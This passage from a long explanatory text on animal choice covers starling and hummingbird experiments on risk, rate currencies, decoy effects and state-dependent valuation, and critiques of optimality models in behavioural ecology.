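Starlings provide little support for the energy budget rule either. In a 1991 experiment by Juan Carlos Reboreda and Kacelnik, birds that were worse at getting food out of the hopper were more risk-prone, as the rule predicts. But the experimenters had not controlled how much food each bird got, so some other difference between the birds could explain the result. Two later attempts to manipulate starlings' food intake, including one by Bateson and Kacelnik (1997) in *Starlings’ preferences for predictable and unpredictable delays to food*, found no effect on the birds' preferences. Tests like these also have to account for state-dependent valuation, in which an animal's hunger when it learned about an option affects how much it values that option later.

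In another of Bateson's experiments, starlings chose among three options and became more risk-averse in colder weather, the opposite of what the energy budget rule predicts. A second threshold could explain this. Suppose a bird needs 10 units of food to survive and 14 to breed as well, and that surviving is worth 5 and breeding another 2. Each of its three options averages 12 units.

| Option | Value when it needs 10 and 14 | Value when it needs 12 and 16 |
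|---|---|---|
| Always 12 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 or 14 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 6 or 18 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

In mild weather, the bird should take a small gamble, because it will survive either way and might be able to breed. When cold weather raises both thresholds by 2 units, it should play safe. Andy Hurly, who developed this model, found that hummingbirds behaved as it predicts. They shifted towards the less variable flowers when he reduced the average amount of nectar and towards the more variable ones when he increased it.

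The model may be right, but it makes the functional explanation much harder to test. With one threshold, colder weather should make a bird gamble more, but with two it can make it gamble less, so a researcher who doesn't know where the thresholds are could explain either result afterwards.

### How memory can make gambles attractive

Kacelnik and Bateson's 1996 review found that animals almost always preferred variable delays to fixed ones, but were usually risk-averse or indifferent when the amount of food varied. The energy budget rule doesn't obviously explain this difference, since a bird that is short of food might benefit from gambling on either delay or amount.

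Scalar expectancy theory offers an explanation based on memory. The psychologist John Gibbon proposed it in 1977 to explain how animals time events, and he and his colleagues applied it to choices between delayed rewards in 1988. In this theory, an animal's memory of an interval has a spread proportional to the interval's length, so the memory of a ten-second wait has twice the spread of the memory of a five-second one. This is a form of Weber's law, under which people's and animals' imprecision in judging a quantity grows in proportion to its size. Reboreda and Kacelnik extended the theory to amounts of food.

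To choose between two options, the animal recalls one example of each and picks the better one. Suppose one option always gives 5 and the other gives 3 or 7, where the numbers are either seeds or seconds. Suppose also that the spread of each memory is 40% of the true value, which is one estimate for starlings.

| What the bird recalls from the variable option | Chance it seems larger than the recalled 5 |
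|---|---|
| A memory of 3 | 20% |
| A memory of 7 | 72% |
| Either, with equal chances | 46% |

The bird remembers 7 so imprecisely that it often seems smaller than 5. It remembers 3 more precisely, so 3 less often seems larger than 5. If the numbers are seeds, the bird wants more, so it chooses the variable option only 46% of the time. If they are seconds of waiting, it wants fewer, so it chooses the variable option 54% of the time. The bird is therefore slightly averse to variable amounts and slightly attracted to variable delays, without calculating risk or considering whether it will survive the night.

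The theory also predicts when the bird should be indifferent. If the variable option gives S or L with equal chances, the bird should choose it half the time when the fixed option F satisfies

(F − S) / √(F² + S²) = (L − F) / √(F² + L²)

The amount of blurring cancels out, leaving F = √(S × L), the geometric mean. For 3 and 7, this is about 4.6. So experimenters can predict the point of indifference without knowing how good the bird's memory is.

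### Six starlings and two keys

Reboreda and Kacelnik's starlings preferred variable delays and showed a weak, statistically non-significant aversion to variable amounts. Bateson and Kacelnik (1995) repeated the experiment with better equipment in *Preferences for fixed and variable food sources*. They trained six young wild-caught starlings to peck at coloured keys for crumbs. One colour always gave five units of food after 20 seconds. The other gave either a variable amount (three or seven units after 20 seconds) or a variable delay (five units after either 2.5 or 60.5 seconds).

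Before each choice, the bird had eight trials with only one key lit, to give it equal experience of both options. Otherwise, an animal that is free to choose might have bad luck with a variable option, avoid it, and never find out that it is usually better. That could produce risk aversion without a preference for certainty.

All six birds strongly preferred the variable option when the delay varied. When the amount varied, they showed no significant preference overall, but their other behaviour suggested a mild aversion to variable amounts. When only one key was lit, they took an average of 29 seconds to accept a variable amount and 17 seconds to accept a fixed one. They also pecked slightly less while waiting for the variable amount.

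Scalar expectancy theory correctly predicts the directions of the birds' preferences, but it predicts a weaker preference for variable delays than the birds showed. With the same 40% spread as before, a wait recalled from the variable option would seem shorter than one recalled from the fixed option about 52% of the time, so a bird that followed the theory would be almost indifferent. Half the time it would recall the 60.5-second wait, which nearly always seems longer than 20 seconds. For amounts, the theory predicts that birds would choose the variable option 46% of the time. It therefore predicts a slightly stronger preference about amounts than about delays, whereas the birds' preference was stronger for delays.

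Comparing several memories at once doesn't solve the problem. If a bird averaged enough remembered delays, it would find that the variable option takes 31.5 seconds on average and would choose the fixed one.

### Two ways to average a rate

The birds might instead be maximizing a different currency. The prey model's currency is the ratio of means, which is the average amount of food divided by the average time it takes. A bird could also calculate a rate for each meal and then average those rates, which gives the mean of ratios. If only the delay counts as time, the starlings' options compare as follows:

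| Currency | Fixed delay of 20 s | Delay of 2.5 or 60.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of means | 5/20 = 0.25 | 5/31.5 = 0.16 |
| Mean of ratios | 5/20 = 0.25 | (5/2.5 + 5/60.5)/2 = 1.04 |

The two currencies give different results because the mean of ratios gives the quick meal as much weight as the slow one, even though the slow one takes 24 times as long. A bird that wants as much food as possible by the end of the day should use the ratio of means.

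The 1995 experiment couldn't fully separate a rule of thumb from internal optimization, because the birds' own hesitation changed how quickly they got food. They hesitated for about 25 seconds before accepting the fixed delay, compared with 5 seconds for the variable one. If that hesitation counts as foraging time, the variable option gave them more food per second. But explaining their preference this way is circular, since they presumably hesitated because they already preferred the variable option.

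In *Rate currencies and the foraging starling*, Bateson and Kacelnik (1996) therefore looked for the fixed delay at which the same six birds had no preference between the two options. The variable option still took either 2.5 or 60.5 seconds. If a bird chose it twice in a row, the fixed option's delay became a second shorter, and if the bird chose the fixed option twice in a row, that delay became a second longer. When they tested the method with a standard that always took 20 seconds, the adjusted delay settled at about 22 seconds, so the method worked reasonably well. Each explanation predicted a different result with the variable option.

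| How the birds might choose | Fixed delay at which they should be indifferent |
|---|---|
| Ratio of means | 31.5 s |
| Mean of ratios, counting the whole trial | 20.7 s |
| Scalar expectancy theory | 12.3 s |
| Mean of ratios, counting delay and eating time | 8.5 s |
| Mean of ratios, counting only the delay | 4.8 s |

The average across the birds was 5.6 seconds, which is close to the last prediction and significantly different from all the others. When the researchers held the fixed delay at each bird's indifference point, the birds chose the variable option between 42% and 58% of the time. The birds can't have been relying only on their latest experience of each option, because the fixed delay would then have drifted towards 60.5 seconds.

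A similar experiment adjusted the amount of food instead. The variable option gave two units after 5 or 20 seconds, and the fixed option took 20 seconds. The birds became indifferent when the fixed option gave about 4.3 units. When calculated from the delay alone, the ratio of means predicts 3.2 units and the mean of ratios predicts 5.

An equation that James Mazur developed from experiments on pigeons fits even better. In it, a reward of size A after a delay of D seconds has a value of A/(1 + KD), where K is close to 1 for pigeons. If K is exactly 1, the equation predicts indifference at 5.6 seconds in the first experiment and 4.5 units in the second. Six birds are too few for such a close match to mean much, but the equation suggests a simple mechanism. A starling could store a value for each key that rises more when food arrives sooner, then choose the key with the higher value. This would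 be a form of model-free learning, in which the bird would not have to imagine either outcome.

The starlings knew more than this mechanism requires. In the 1995 experiment, while they waited on the variable key, their pecking peaked at around 2.5 seconds, dropped almost to zero if no food came, and rose again towards 60.5 seconds. They had evidently learned both delays separately. An optimizer could have used that information to get more food, but the starlings chose as if they had averaged the rates. Ignorance of the delays can't explain this, although the starlings may find it difficult to combine delays and amounts in the right way.

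### Newer problems for scalar expectancy theory

Houston and Rosenström argue that memory errors alone can't support a general theory of risk. When a variable option gives two equally likely amounts, scalar expectancy theory always predicts that an animal will prefer a fixed amount with the same average. But they list 15 studies in which animals preferred the variable option, including pigeons, rats, macaques and Siberian jays. In one of these studies, from 2022, gorillas and orangutans were risk-prone when food was hidden under one of several cups, but indifferent when a single cup had the same chance of covering food. The odds and amounts were identical, so neither the energy budget rule nor imprecise memories of the amounts can explain the difference.

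The theory also predicts choices that are too random. Suppose a pigeon chooses between an option that takes 4 or 12 seconds and one that takes 10 or 30. Under the theory, it will recall the 12 and the 10 a quarter of the time and, if its memory is good, pick the slower option. Houston and Rosenström compared predictions like this with Mazur's data and found that pigeons rarely chose the slower option. According to their review, starlings also prefer random delays to delays that alternate regularly, even when the average and variability are similar. A theory in which animals remember only how often each delay occurs doesn't obviously explain this preference.

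A different experiment could separate scalar expectancy theory from the mean of ratios more cleanly. Houston and Rosenström show that the theory can predict an aversion to variable delays if the long delay is more common than the short one. Suppose a bird waits 60.5 seconds three-quarters of the time and 2.5 seconds the rest of the time, an average of 46 seconds. If the spread of its memory is 20%, the theory predicts that it will choose this option over a fixed 46-second delay only 38% of the time. But a bird that maximizes the mean of ratios, counting only the delay, should strongly prefer the variable option, because it gives a rate five times as high.

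### Rewards that disappear while a bird waits

Evolution could still explain why starlings overvalue quick meals. In the wild, a bird that waits for food may lose it to a competitor or have to flee from a predator. If it loses 5% of rewards per second of waiting, the fixed reward, 20 seconds away, has a 37% chance of still being there. The variable reward is better, with an 88% chance after 2.5 seconds and 5% after 60.5, or 47% on average. If the bird loses only 1% per second, the fixed reward is better, at 82% compared with 76%.

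But the rate of loss would have to be much higher to explain why the starlings were indifferent at 5.6 seconds. About half of all rewards would have to disappear every three seconds, which seems too fast for a starling looking for grubs. Models in which the risk of loss is uncertain can produce Mazur's equation instead. But if K is 1 and the equation describes the actual chance that food will still be there, half of all rewards would disappear in the first second.

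Bateson and Kacelnik also object that their birds had completed thousands of trials without losing a reward. A starling that based its choices on the estimated risk of loss should have learned that waiting was safe. Supporters of the evolutionary explanation could reply that selection gave starlings a fixed impatience, which persists where it no longer helps. Bateson and Kacelnik doubt this because birds can learn whether rewards are uncertain. But a bird could learn this and still have a built-in preference for quick food. An experimenter could test whether the preference is fixed by interrupting some waits and seeing whether birds become more impatient, then more patient again when the interruptions stop.

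Another possibility is that the mean of ratios works well enough in the wild. The experiment used an unusually short delay and an unusually long one to make the two currencies give different predictions. With delays of 8 or 12 seconds, the ratio of means predicts indifference at 10 seconds and the mean of ratios predicts it at 9.6, so a starling would lose very little by using the wrong one.

The birds seemed to ignore the 40 seconds between the end of one meal and the start of the next trial. Bateson and Kacelnik suggest that selection may never have favoured counting that time, because a wild starling is never forced to wait after eating before choosing again. They describe this explanation as untested.

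### Pea plants that appear to gamble

In 2016, Efrat Dener, Kacelnik and Hagai Shemesh reported that pea plants can also switch between safe and risky options. The University of Oxford's *Not so pea-brained after all! Pea plants demonstrate ability to ‘gamble’* (2016) describes how the researchers split each plant's roots between two pots. Both pots had the same average nutrient concentration, but it was constant in one and varied in the other. When the average was below 0.01 grams per litre, the plants grew more roots in the variable pot. When it was 0.15 or higher, they grew more in the constant pot.

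This is the switch that the energy budget rule predicts and that most animal experiments have failed to find. In the commentary *Decision-Making*, Schmid (2016) calls the plants' choice rational and says that such choices are rare in animals. Kacelnik was more cautious, saying that the result didn't make plants intelligent in the way animals are, and that nobody yet knew how plants sensed variability or whether they had evolved a specific response to risk.

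A plant could produce the same pattern without comparing the pots. Suppose the roots in each pot respond only to the nutrients around them and grow at a rate of c²/(1 + c²), where c is the local concentration in suitable units. In the variable pot, the concentration is zero half the time and twice the average the other half.

| Average concentration | Growth in constant pot | Average growth in variable pot |
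|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.47 |

When nutrients are scarce, an occasional rich period produces a lot of growth. When they are plentiful, the roots are already growing nearly as fast as they can, so a rich period adds little and a poor one slows growth a lot. The plant as a whole would then be as-if optimal if the switch improves its fitness, even though no part of it contains a representation of risk.

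Houston and Rosenström dispute that last condition. Dener and colleagues predicted the best strategy by measuring how well plants did at various constant nutrient levels and using the results to estimate their fitness when the levels changed. The energy budget rule assumes that only total food matters, so a bird does equally well whether it eats its six seeds in the morning or the afternoon. But a plant that gets its nutrients early can grow more roots and collect more later. Houston and Rosenström therefore accept that the peas responded to variability, but not that they responded in the best way.

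## Decoys, hunger and the value an animal gives its options

In the experiments on variable delays, researchers worked out the starlings' currency from their choices between two keys at a time. This works only if each key's value to the bird stays the same whatever else is on offer. An internal optimizer that knew what each key delivered should choose consistently in this narrow sense, which economists call "rational". If a useless third option changes an animal's choice between the first two, the animal may be using a rule that ranks options against each other instead of working out what each is worth.

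### What fixed values predict

Most models of choice turn values into choices with the ratio rule:

P(choosing an option) = its value / total value of all the options on offer

Suppose an animal gives A a value of 6 and B a value of 4. It then chooses A 60% of the time and B 40%. If the experimenter adds a poor option, C, with a value of 2, the shares become 50%, 33% and 17%. The animal chooses both A and B less often, but it still chooses A three times for every two times it chooses B. Biologists call this the constant-ratio rule.

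Regularity is the weaker requirement that adding an option should never raise another option's share of all choices. Transitivity is about pairs of options, and requires that if an animal prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.

| Choices once C is on offer | A | B | C | Constant ratio | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | 50% | 33% | 17% | Holds | Holds |
| Mild decoy effect | 55% | 28% | 17% | Broken | Holds |
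| Strong decoy effect | 65% | 18% | 17% | Broken | Broken |

People often break these rules. *Economic foraging in a floral marketplace* (Hemingway, DeVore and Muth, 2024) gives the example of a five-star restaurant 25 minutes away and a three-star one 5 minutes away. More people will choose the five-star restaurant if there is also a four-star one 35 minutes away. The four-star restaurant is a decoy because it is worse than the five-star one in both rating and distance, but worse than the three-star one only in distance.

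A simple rule that would produce this effect is to rank the restaurants for quality and for distance, add the two ranks, and pick the lowest total. With two restaurants, each ranks first on one measure and second on the other, so they tie at 3. With the decoy added, the five-star restaurant still totals 3, but the three-star one drops to third for quality and totals 4.

### Decoys for hummingbirds, bees and a slime mould

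In *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays* (2002), Shafir, Waite and Smith found that honeybees and gray jays both changed their relative preference between two options when a third became available. They concluded that behavioural ecologists should build such effects into their models.

In the same year, *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour* (Bateson, Healy and Hurly, 2002) reported a test on 16 wild rufous hummingbirds in Canada. The birds fed from wells of sugar water in a plastic plate, with coloured rings to show what each well held. One kind of well, or "flower", held 45 microlitres of 30% sugar and another held 15 microlitres of 40% sugar. The decoy held 10 microlitres of 35% sugar, so it was both smaller and less sweet than the 15-microlitre flower. If hummingbirds chose flowers the way people choose restaurants,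 the decoy should have made the 15-microlitre flower more popular.

| Flower | Share without decoy | Share with decoy, if values are fixed | Actual share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, weaker | 59% | 49% | 54% |
| Small, sweet | 41% | 34% | 28% |
| Decoy | – | 17% | 17% |

The decoy drew visits disproportionately from the small, sweet flower. Among visits to the two original flowers, the large one's share rose from 59% to 66%, a statistically significant change, but opposite to the human effect. Bateson and colleagues suggest that the birds mostly paid attention to volume, which varied much more than sweetness. The decoy was closest in volume to the small, sweet flower, so it might have competed mainly with that flower.

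On average, the birds broke the constant-ratio rule but not regularity. Seven birds chose one of the original flowers more often after the decoy was added, but their increases were only 1 to 9 visits in 100. Differences of about 7 are common by chance in samples of this size, so no single bird's increase is convincing evidence that it broke regularity.

A second experiment came closer to the human result. In *Context-dependent foraging decisions in rufous hummingbirds* (2003), the same researchers offered birds a choice between a flower with 20 microlitres of 40% sugar and one with 40 microlitres of 20% sugar. They then added one of two decoys, each worse in both volume and concentration than one of the original flowers. Each decoy increased the birds' preference for the flower it was worse than.

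Even an organism without a brain can show a decoy effect. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single large cell that spreads out to find food. In 2011, Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman reported that its choices between foods were transitive but depended on which other foods were available. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* reports that starved slime moulds chose their favourite of two foods much more often after the researchers added a third that was worse than either.

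A decoy can also affect an animal's senses before the animal evaluates anything. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* traces a worm's violations of transitivity and regularity to interactions between options within single sensory neurons. If one smell changes how strongly a neuron responds to another smell, even an optimizer relying on that neuron would choose inconsistently.

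Decoy effects are common but not universal. Hemingway and colleagues report that fruit-eating bats show them, while frog-eating bats choosing between frog calls do not. According to *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, colonies of house-hunting *Temnothorax* ants avoid them in some situations. Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) found in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* that male fruit flies rank different types of female consistently. The males' choices are therefore transitive, but a fly following a fixed rule about smell or movement could be just as consistent.

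### Was it the decoy or the hunger?

An experimenter can tell a person what the options are, but an animal has to learn by trying them. Adding a decoy can also make the animal hungrier, because it gets less food if it keeps trying the poor option. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, argue that hunger could explain some supposedly irrational choices. For example, a woman might prefer lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Her appetite has changed between choices, so her preferences are not inconsistent.

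They tested this on starlings, using coloured keys that gave different amounts of food after different delays. Each trial ended with a 60-second gap.

| Option | Units of food | Delay | Food per second of delay | Food per second, including the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 | 10 s | 0.50 | 0.071 |
| Small | 2 | 4 s | 0.50 | 0.031 |
| Large decoy | 5 | 20 s | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| Small decoy | 1 | 4 s | 0.25 | 0.016 |

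The two main options are equal if a bird counts only the delay, as the starlings in the earlier experiments seemed to do. The decoys are equal by that measure too, but when the gap is included, the large decoy gives four times as much food as the small one. Birds that trained with the large decoy were therefore better fed.

The researchers first tested ten starlings without decoys, giving them free food to match what each decoy would have provided. The birds preferred the large option more strongly when they got less free food. Two groups of six starlings then trained with the decoys. The researchers let the birds' intake differ between decoys in one group and used extra food to equalize it in the other.

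| Experiment | Did birds on the poorer diet prefer the large option more? |
|---|---|
| No decoys, free food | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Decoys, unequal intake | Apparently (p = 0.06) |
| Decoys, equal intake | No detectable difference (p = 0.68) |

Here p is the probability of a difference at least this big if the diet had no effect. Six birds are too few to show that decoys have no effect once intake is equal, but the direction of the result is informative. If starlings compared options one feature at a time, the large decoy should have made the large option more attractive, because the large option gave the same five units sooner. Instead, birds in the group with unequal intake tended to choose the large option less often when the large decoy was present, as expected from the first experiment given their better diet.

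The birds also chose with and without the decoy in the same sessions, which kept hunger the same across the two conditions. In this comparison, the decoy made no significant difference in either group. Regularity seemed to fail only when the researchers compared choices across the two diets in the group with unequal intake. The small option then had a larger share with the large decoy present than in two-way choices on the poorer diet.

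Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that hunger makes starlings favour the large option because choosing the smaller meal harms a hungry bird more than a well-fed one. Suppose a bird's fitness is the square root of its reserves. If it has 4 units in reserve, a five-unit meal brings its fitness to 3 and a two-unit meal brings it to 2.45, a difference of 0.55. If it has 20 units, the difference between the two meals is only 0.31. A bird that makes fewer mistakes when they matter more would then choose the large option more often when hungry. Alternatively, the well-fed birds may just have been less motivated and paid less attention. They took longer to start pecking even when only one key was available.

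### Can hunger explain the other decoy effects?

Schuck-Paim and colleagues also reinterpreted an experiment on grey jays that Tom Waite published in 2001. One group of jays first made 25 choices between one raisin and three, while another made 25 choices between two options of one raisin each. Both groups then chose between one raisin 0.3 metres inside a tube and three raisins 0.7 metres inside, which probably felt more dangerous to fetch. The second group was more willing to go for the three raisins. This could be a contrast effect, but the second group had also collected only about 25 raisins per bird, compared with 62 in the first, so they had more reason to take a risk.

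Hunger is a less convincing explanation for the hummingbirds. In the 2002 experiment, the decoy gave less energy than the other flowers, but the birds visited it only 17% of the time. By the researchers' estimates for each flower, the birds' average gain fell about 5%, from about 88 to 84 joules per second. They could have made up the difference by visiting a few more flowers, though the researchers would need to check how often the birds fed.

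The 2003 result is even harder to explain by hunger. The two original flowers contained roughly the same amount of sugar, and each decoy contained about three-eighths as much. The decoys should have left the birds about equally hungry, yet they shifted the birds' preferences in opposite directions. Morgan, Hurly and colleagues nevertheless say in *Context-dependent decisions among options varying in a single dimension* (2012) that the earlier experiments couldn't entirely rule out an effect of energy.

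Morgan and colleagues simplified the choice by varying only one feature at a time. When they added weak sugar water to a choice between medium and strong, the hummingbirds became less keen on the strong one, although hunger should have made them keener. But adding the medium solution to a choice between weak and strong made the strong one more popular, and adding options that differed only in flower length had no effect. The researchers found that no single theory explained all of these results. Each test used only five to eight birds.

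A follow-up, *Individual differences in decision making by foraging hummingbirds* (2014), again tested hummingbirds with two decoys. Each bird increased its preference for the same flower whichever decoy was present, but different birds favoured different flowers. Neither a human-like decoy effect nor a need for energy readily explains this, so the clear result from 2003 does not seem to be general.

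Hemingway and colleagues gave bumblebees a choice between two artificial flowers, one with 30% sugar that was always full and one with 50% sugar that was full only half the time. Adding a decoy with 20% sugar that was full three-quarters of the time increased the bees' relative preference for the always-full flower, as the researchers had predicted (p = 0.04). They also predicted that a different decoy, with 40% sugar but full only a quarter of the time, would increase preference for the 50% flower. It had no significant effect, and if anything preferences moved the other way.

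Both groups of bees therefore moved towards the always-full flower, which also gave slightly more sugar per visit. Bees making up for a poor spell of foraging could produce the same pattern. However, bees did shift towards the sweeter flower if they had visited the second decoy more often, as a decoy effect would predict. In another experiment, bees that had met a flower with weak nectar chose the medium flower over the strong one more often than bees that had not. Hemingway and colleagues think bees judge sweetness by contrast, so medium nectar tastes better after weak nectar. A bee can taste sweetness in one sip, but it has to visit several flowers to find out how often they are full.

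### Food learned about when hungry

Hunger can also affect choices long after it has passed, through state-dependent valuation. On the square-root curve above, a five-unit meal raises fitness by 1 if the bird has 4 units in reserve, but by only 0.53 if it has 20. A bird that remembered the size of the improvement, rather than the size of the meal, would value the meal it ate when hungrier almost twice as much as the other.

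In 2004, Barnaby Marsh, Cynthia Schuck-Paim and Alex Kacelnik taught starlings about one option when they were hungry and another when they had just eaten. Both options gave the same reward. The researchers then let the birds choose between them, sometimes when hungry and sometimes when fed. Testing in both states matters because the birds might choose in at least three ways.

| What guides the choice | Tested when hungry | Tested when fed |
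|---|---|---|
| What each option is worth now | No preference | No preference |
| How much each option helped in the past | Prefers "hungry" option | Prefers "hungry" option |
| Which option goes with the present state | Prefers "hungry" option | Prefers "fed" option |

Testing only hungry birds couldn't have distinguished the second explanation from the third. The starlings preferred the option they had learned about while hungry, whether or not they were hungry at the test, which fits the second explanation. In 2006, Lorena Pompilio, Kacelnik and Spencer Behmer found the same in desert locusts that had learned to associate two smells with identical food.

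Hunger during learning can lead an animal to choose the worse option later. Pompilio and Kacelnik reported in 2005 that starlings sometimes preferred the longer of two delays to food if they had been hungrier when they learned about it.

An optimizer that compared the two upcoming meals should see that they are the same. The starlings and locusts seem instead to have relied on stored values, as in model-free learning. But food may taste stronger to a hungry animal, and an optimizer that remembered the meals as different for that reason would also prefer the "hungry" option. To check this, an experimenter could feed the animals both foods when they are equally hungry, away from the keys or smells that normally go with them. If the preference disappeared at the next choice, the animals must have updated what they expected to get. If it persisted, stored values would be the better explanation.

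State-dependent valuation probably causes few problems in the wild. An animal that meets all its food sources in a similar mix of states will usually remember the best ones as having helped most. The experiments cause a mistake by presenting one option only when the animal is hungry.

### Choosing without comparing

Even when an animal reliably picks the better of two options, it may not have compared them. In the sequential choice model, which Kacelnik's group developed for starlings, the animal has learned how eagerly to accept each option when it appears alone. If two options appear together, each triggers its own response, and the animal takes whichever option triggers one first. Scalar expectancy theory, by contrast, does involve a comparison.

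The model predicts choices from how long an animal takes to accept each option on its own. Suppose a starling takes 1, 3 or 5 seconds to peck key A, with equal chances, and 2, 4 or 6 seconds to peck key B. A comes first in six of the nine equally likely combinations, so the bird should choose A 67% of the time. It should also respond faster when it has a choice, because it makes whichever response comes first. Its average would be 2.4 seconds, compared with 3 for A alone and 4 for B alone. If the bird had to stop and compare the keys, it should take longer.

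In 2020, Tiago Monteiro, Marco Vasconcelos and Kacelnik reported that the time starlings took to accept an option presented alone accurately predicted their choices between options, and that choosing took no extra time. The earlier experiment on variable delays fits this pattern, since the birds accepted their preferred option much faster.

A race like this can never break regularity as long as adding an option doesn't change the timing of the other responses, because a third option can't make either of the other two win more often. But it can break the constant-ratio rule. Suppose the experimenter adds key C, which the starling pecks after 3.5 seconds two-thirds of the time and after 9 seconds otherwise. With only B and C lit, the bird would choose B slightly more often than C, so C is the worst of the three. With all three keys lit, the bird should choose A 59% of the time, B 26% and C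 15%. Among choices of A or B, A's share has risen from 67% to 70%.

On average in the 2002 hummingbird experiment, regularity held, but the large flower's share of visits rose relative to the small one's. An animal that never compared its options could produce this result, so it is weaker evidence for comparison than it first seems. The 2003 result would be harder to explain with a simple race if either decoy raised a flower's share of all visits, not just its share relative to the other flower.

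The race also isn't internal optimization in the full sense, because nothing in it picks the option with the highest score. The bird could still have evaluated each key in some way to decide how eagerly to accept it, so we can't tell from the response times alone where the values came from.

### When a decoy carries information

A decoy effect may not be a mistake even when hunger can't explain it. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, show that an animal can violate both transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives (the requirement that preference between two options not depend on a third) while gaining food as fast as possible. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, their argument requires that the options in view indicate what will be available soon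 and that at least one option take a different amount of time to handle.

In the prey model, for example, an item is worth e − R × h, as before, where R is the rate of gain available elsewhere. Suppose A gives 4 units in 4 seconds, B gives 9 units in 12 seconds, and C gives 6 units in 7 seconds. C is found only in rich places, where R is 0.8. If C isn't in view, the animal is in a poor place, where R is 0.5.

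| Items in view | R | Worth of A | Worth of B | Worth of C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | – | B |
| A and C | 0.8 | 0.8 | – | 0.4 | A |
| B and C | 0.8 | – | −0.6 | 0.4 | C |
| A, B and C | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.4 | A |

The animal should prefer B to A, A to C, and C to B, so its preferences form a circle. Adding C should also make it switch from B to A, even though it never eats C when A is there, because the sight of C means that better food is nearby and the animal shouldn't spend 12 seconds on B. If all three items took equally long to handle, R would reduce their values by the same amount and the ranking would never change.

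The economist Herbert Gintis told Nature News in *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014) that there was "nothing anomalous or even surprising" in this. He argued that there were more than three options, because the same food is a different option when the chances of finding other food are different. That is reasonable, but it makes regularity a poor test for optimizers, because an experimenter who doesn't know what an animal expects to find next can't tell whether its preferences are inconsistent.

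The explanation also has limits, because the model produces violations of independence only when options may be unavailable in future, as *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* points out. In the hummingbird experiments, the researchers refilled the flowers after every feeding bout, and the decoy gave no information about future options. A bird that worked out the best choice from its recent experience should have learned to ignore the decoy. Natural selection could still have given hummingbirds a rule that uses poor flowers as evidence about the surrounding area, because in the wild they often are.

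*Irrational choice and the value of information* similarly explains why starlings lose food by choosing an option that provides useless information. In the wild, a starling that learns food isn't coming can look elsewhere, but in the experiment it has to wait. The paper attributes the optimization to natural selection, "not the real-time behaving organism".

Latty suggested to Nature News that researchers could train animals with foods that differ in how likely they are to disappear and reappear. To test whether the animals use this information to evaluate their options, researchers could teach one group that C means a rich place and another that it means a poor one, without presenting A or B during training. When all three items first appear together, optimizers in the first group should take A and those in the second should take B. Animals with a fixed response to C should make the same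 choice in both groups.

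## The dispute over testing optimality models

The hummingbirds that responded to decoys chose badly by the researchers' standard, so biologists looked for conditions in which those choices would be good. They did much the same when great tits showed partial preferences and when small birds failed to follow the energy budget rule. Critics have argued since the 1970s that biologists can always find such conditions, and that optimality models therefore never fail a test.

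An optimality model specifies the options open to an animal, a currency to be maximized, and constraints, which are limits on what the animal can sense, remember or do. Biologists then calculate which option yields the most of that currency and compare it with what animals do. According to *Optimality Explanations*, they usually also assume that natural selection moves a population to the best option and overcomes other influences, such as random changes in gene frequencies.

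### Stories that always get replaced

A dome resting on rounded arches always has spandrels, the tapering triangular spaces where two arches meet. At St Mark's in Venice, the artists fitted mosaics to these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect designed the spaces for the mosaics. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) argue that biologists often make the same kind of mistake when they divide an animal into traits and explain each one as selection's solution to a problem. If a trait looks poor, Gould and Lewontin say, biologists call it a compromise with some other trait.

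Gould and Lewontin accept that selection produces adaptations and that any particular adaptive story may be right. They complain that when one story fails, biologists replace it with another instead of considering a different kind of explanation.

Gould and Lewontin's main example comes from mountain bluebirds. In 1976, David Barash put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the resident males were away. He did this once before the females laid and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The first time, the returning males attacked both the stuffed bird and their mates. Their attacks on the stuffed bird then declined, and their attacks on their mates almost stopped. Barash concluded that males guard against rivals while a rival could still father the chicks. But the males may just have got used to the stuffed bird. Gould and Lewontin point out that Barash could have checked this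 by showing some males the stuffed bird for the first time after the eggs had appeared.

Another team repeated the experiment on eastern bluebirds, with some changes, and found that males never attacked their mates after encountering the model. The team suggested that replacement mates might be scarcer in this species, so a male that drove his mate away might not find another, and said that both studies fitted evolutionary theory. This explanation may be true, but neither result is evidence for a theory that fits opposite results equally well.

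### Eight complaints about foraging models

Pierce and Ollason (1987), in *Eight Reasons Why Optimal Foraging Theory Is a Complete Waste of Time*, made a similar case against foraging models in particular. Their most basic objection is that nobody can divide an animal's life into separate problems. For example, a bird that keeps looking up for hawks gains less energy per minute than it could. A biologist may say its real task is to feed while avoiding hawks, but often only after seeing that it doesn't gain energy as fast as possible. Pierce and Ollason conclude that someone who can choose a behaviour's function after observing it can make any behaviour look optimal.

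They cite a 1977 experiment by Richard Cowie on great tits feeding in patches. A patch yields less and less as a bird empties it, so at some point the bird should move on. Cowie's birds stayed longer than his model predicted. He had assumed that travelling between patches used about as much energy as searching within one. When he accounted for the extra energy used in travelling, the model predicted longer stays and fitted the data, because a bird does better to take more from each patch when reaching the next one uses more energy.

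Pierce and Ollason object that Cowie should have measured these costs experimentally before concluding that the birds foraged optimally. They compare such repairs to the extra circles that astronomers once added to their models of planets orbiting the earth. The circles made the predictions very accurate, even though the planets don't orbit the earth.

### What a test tests

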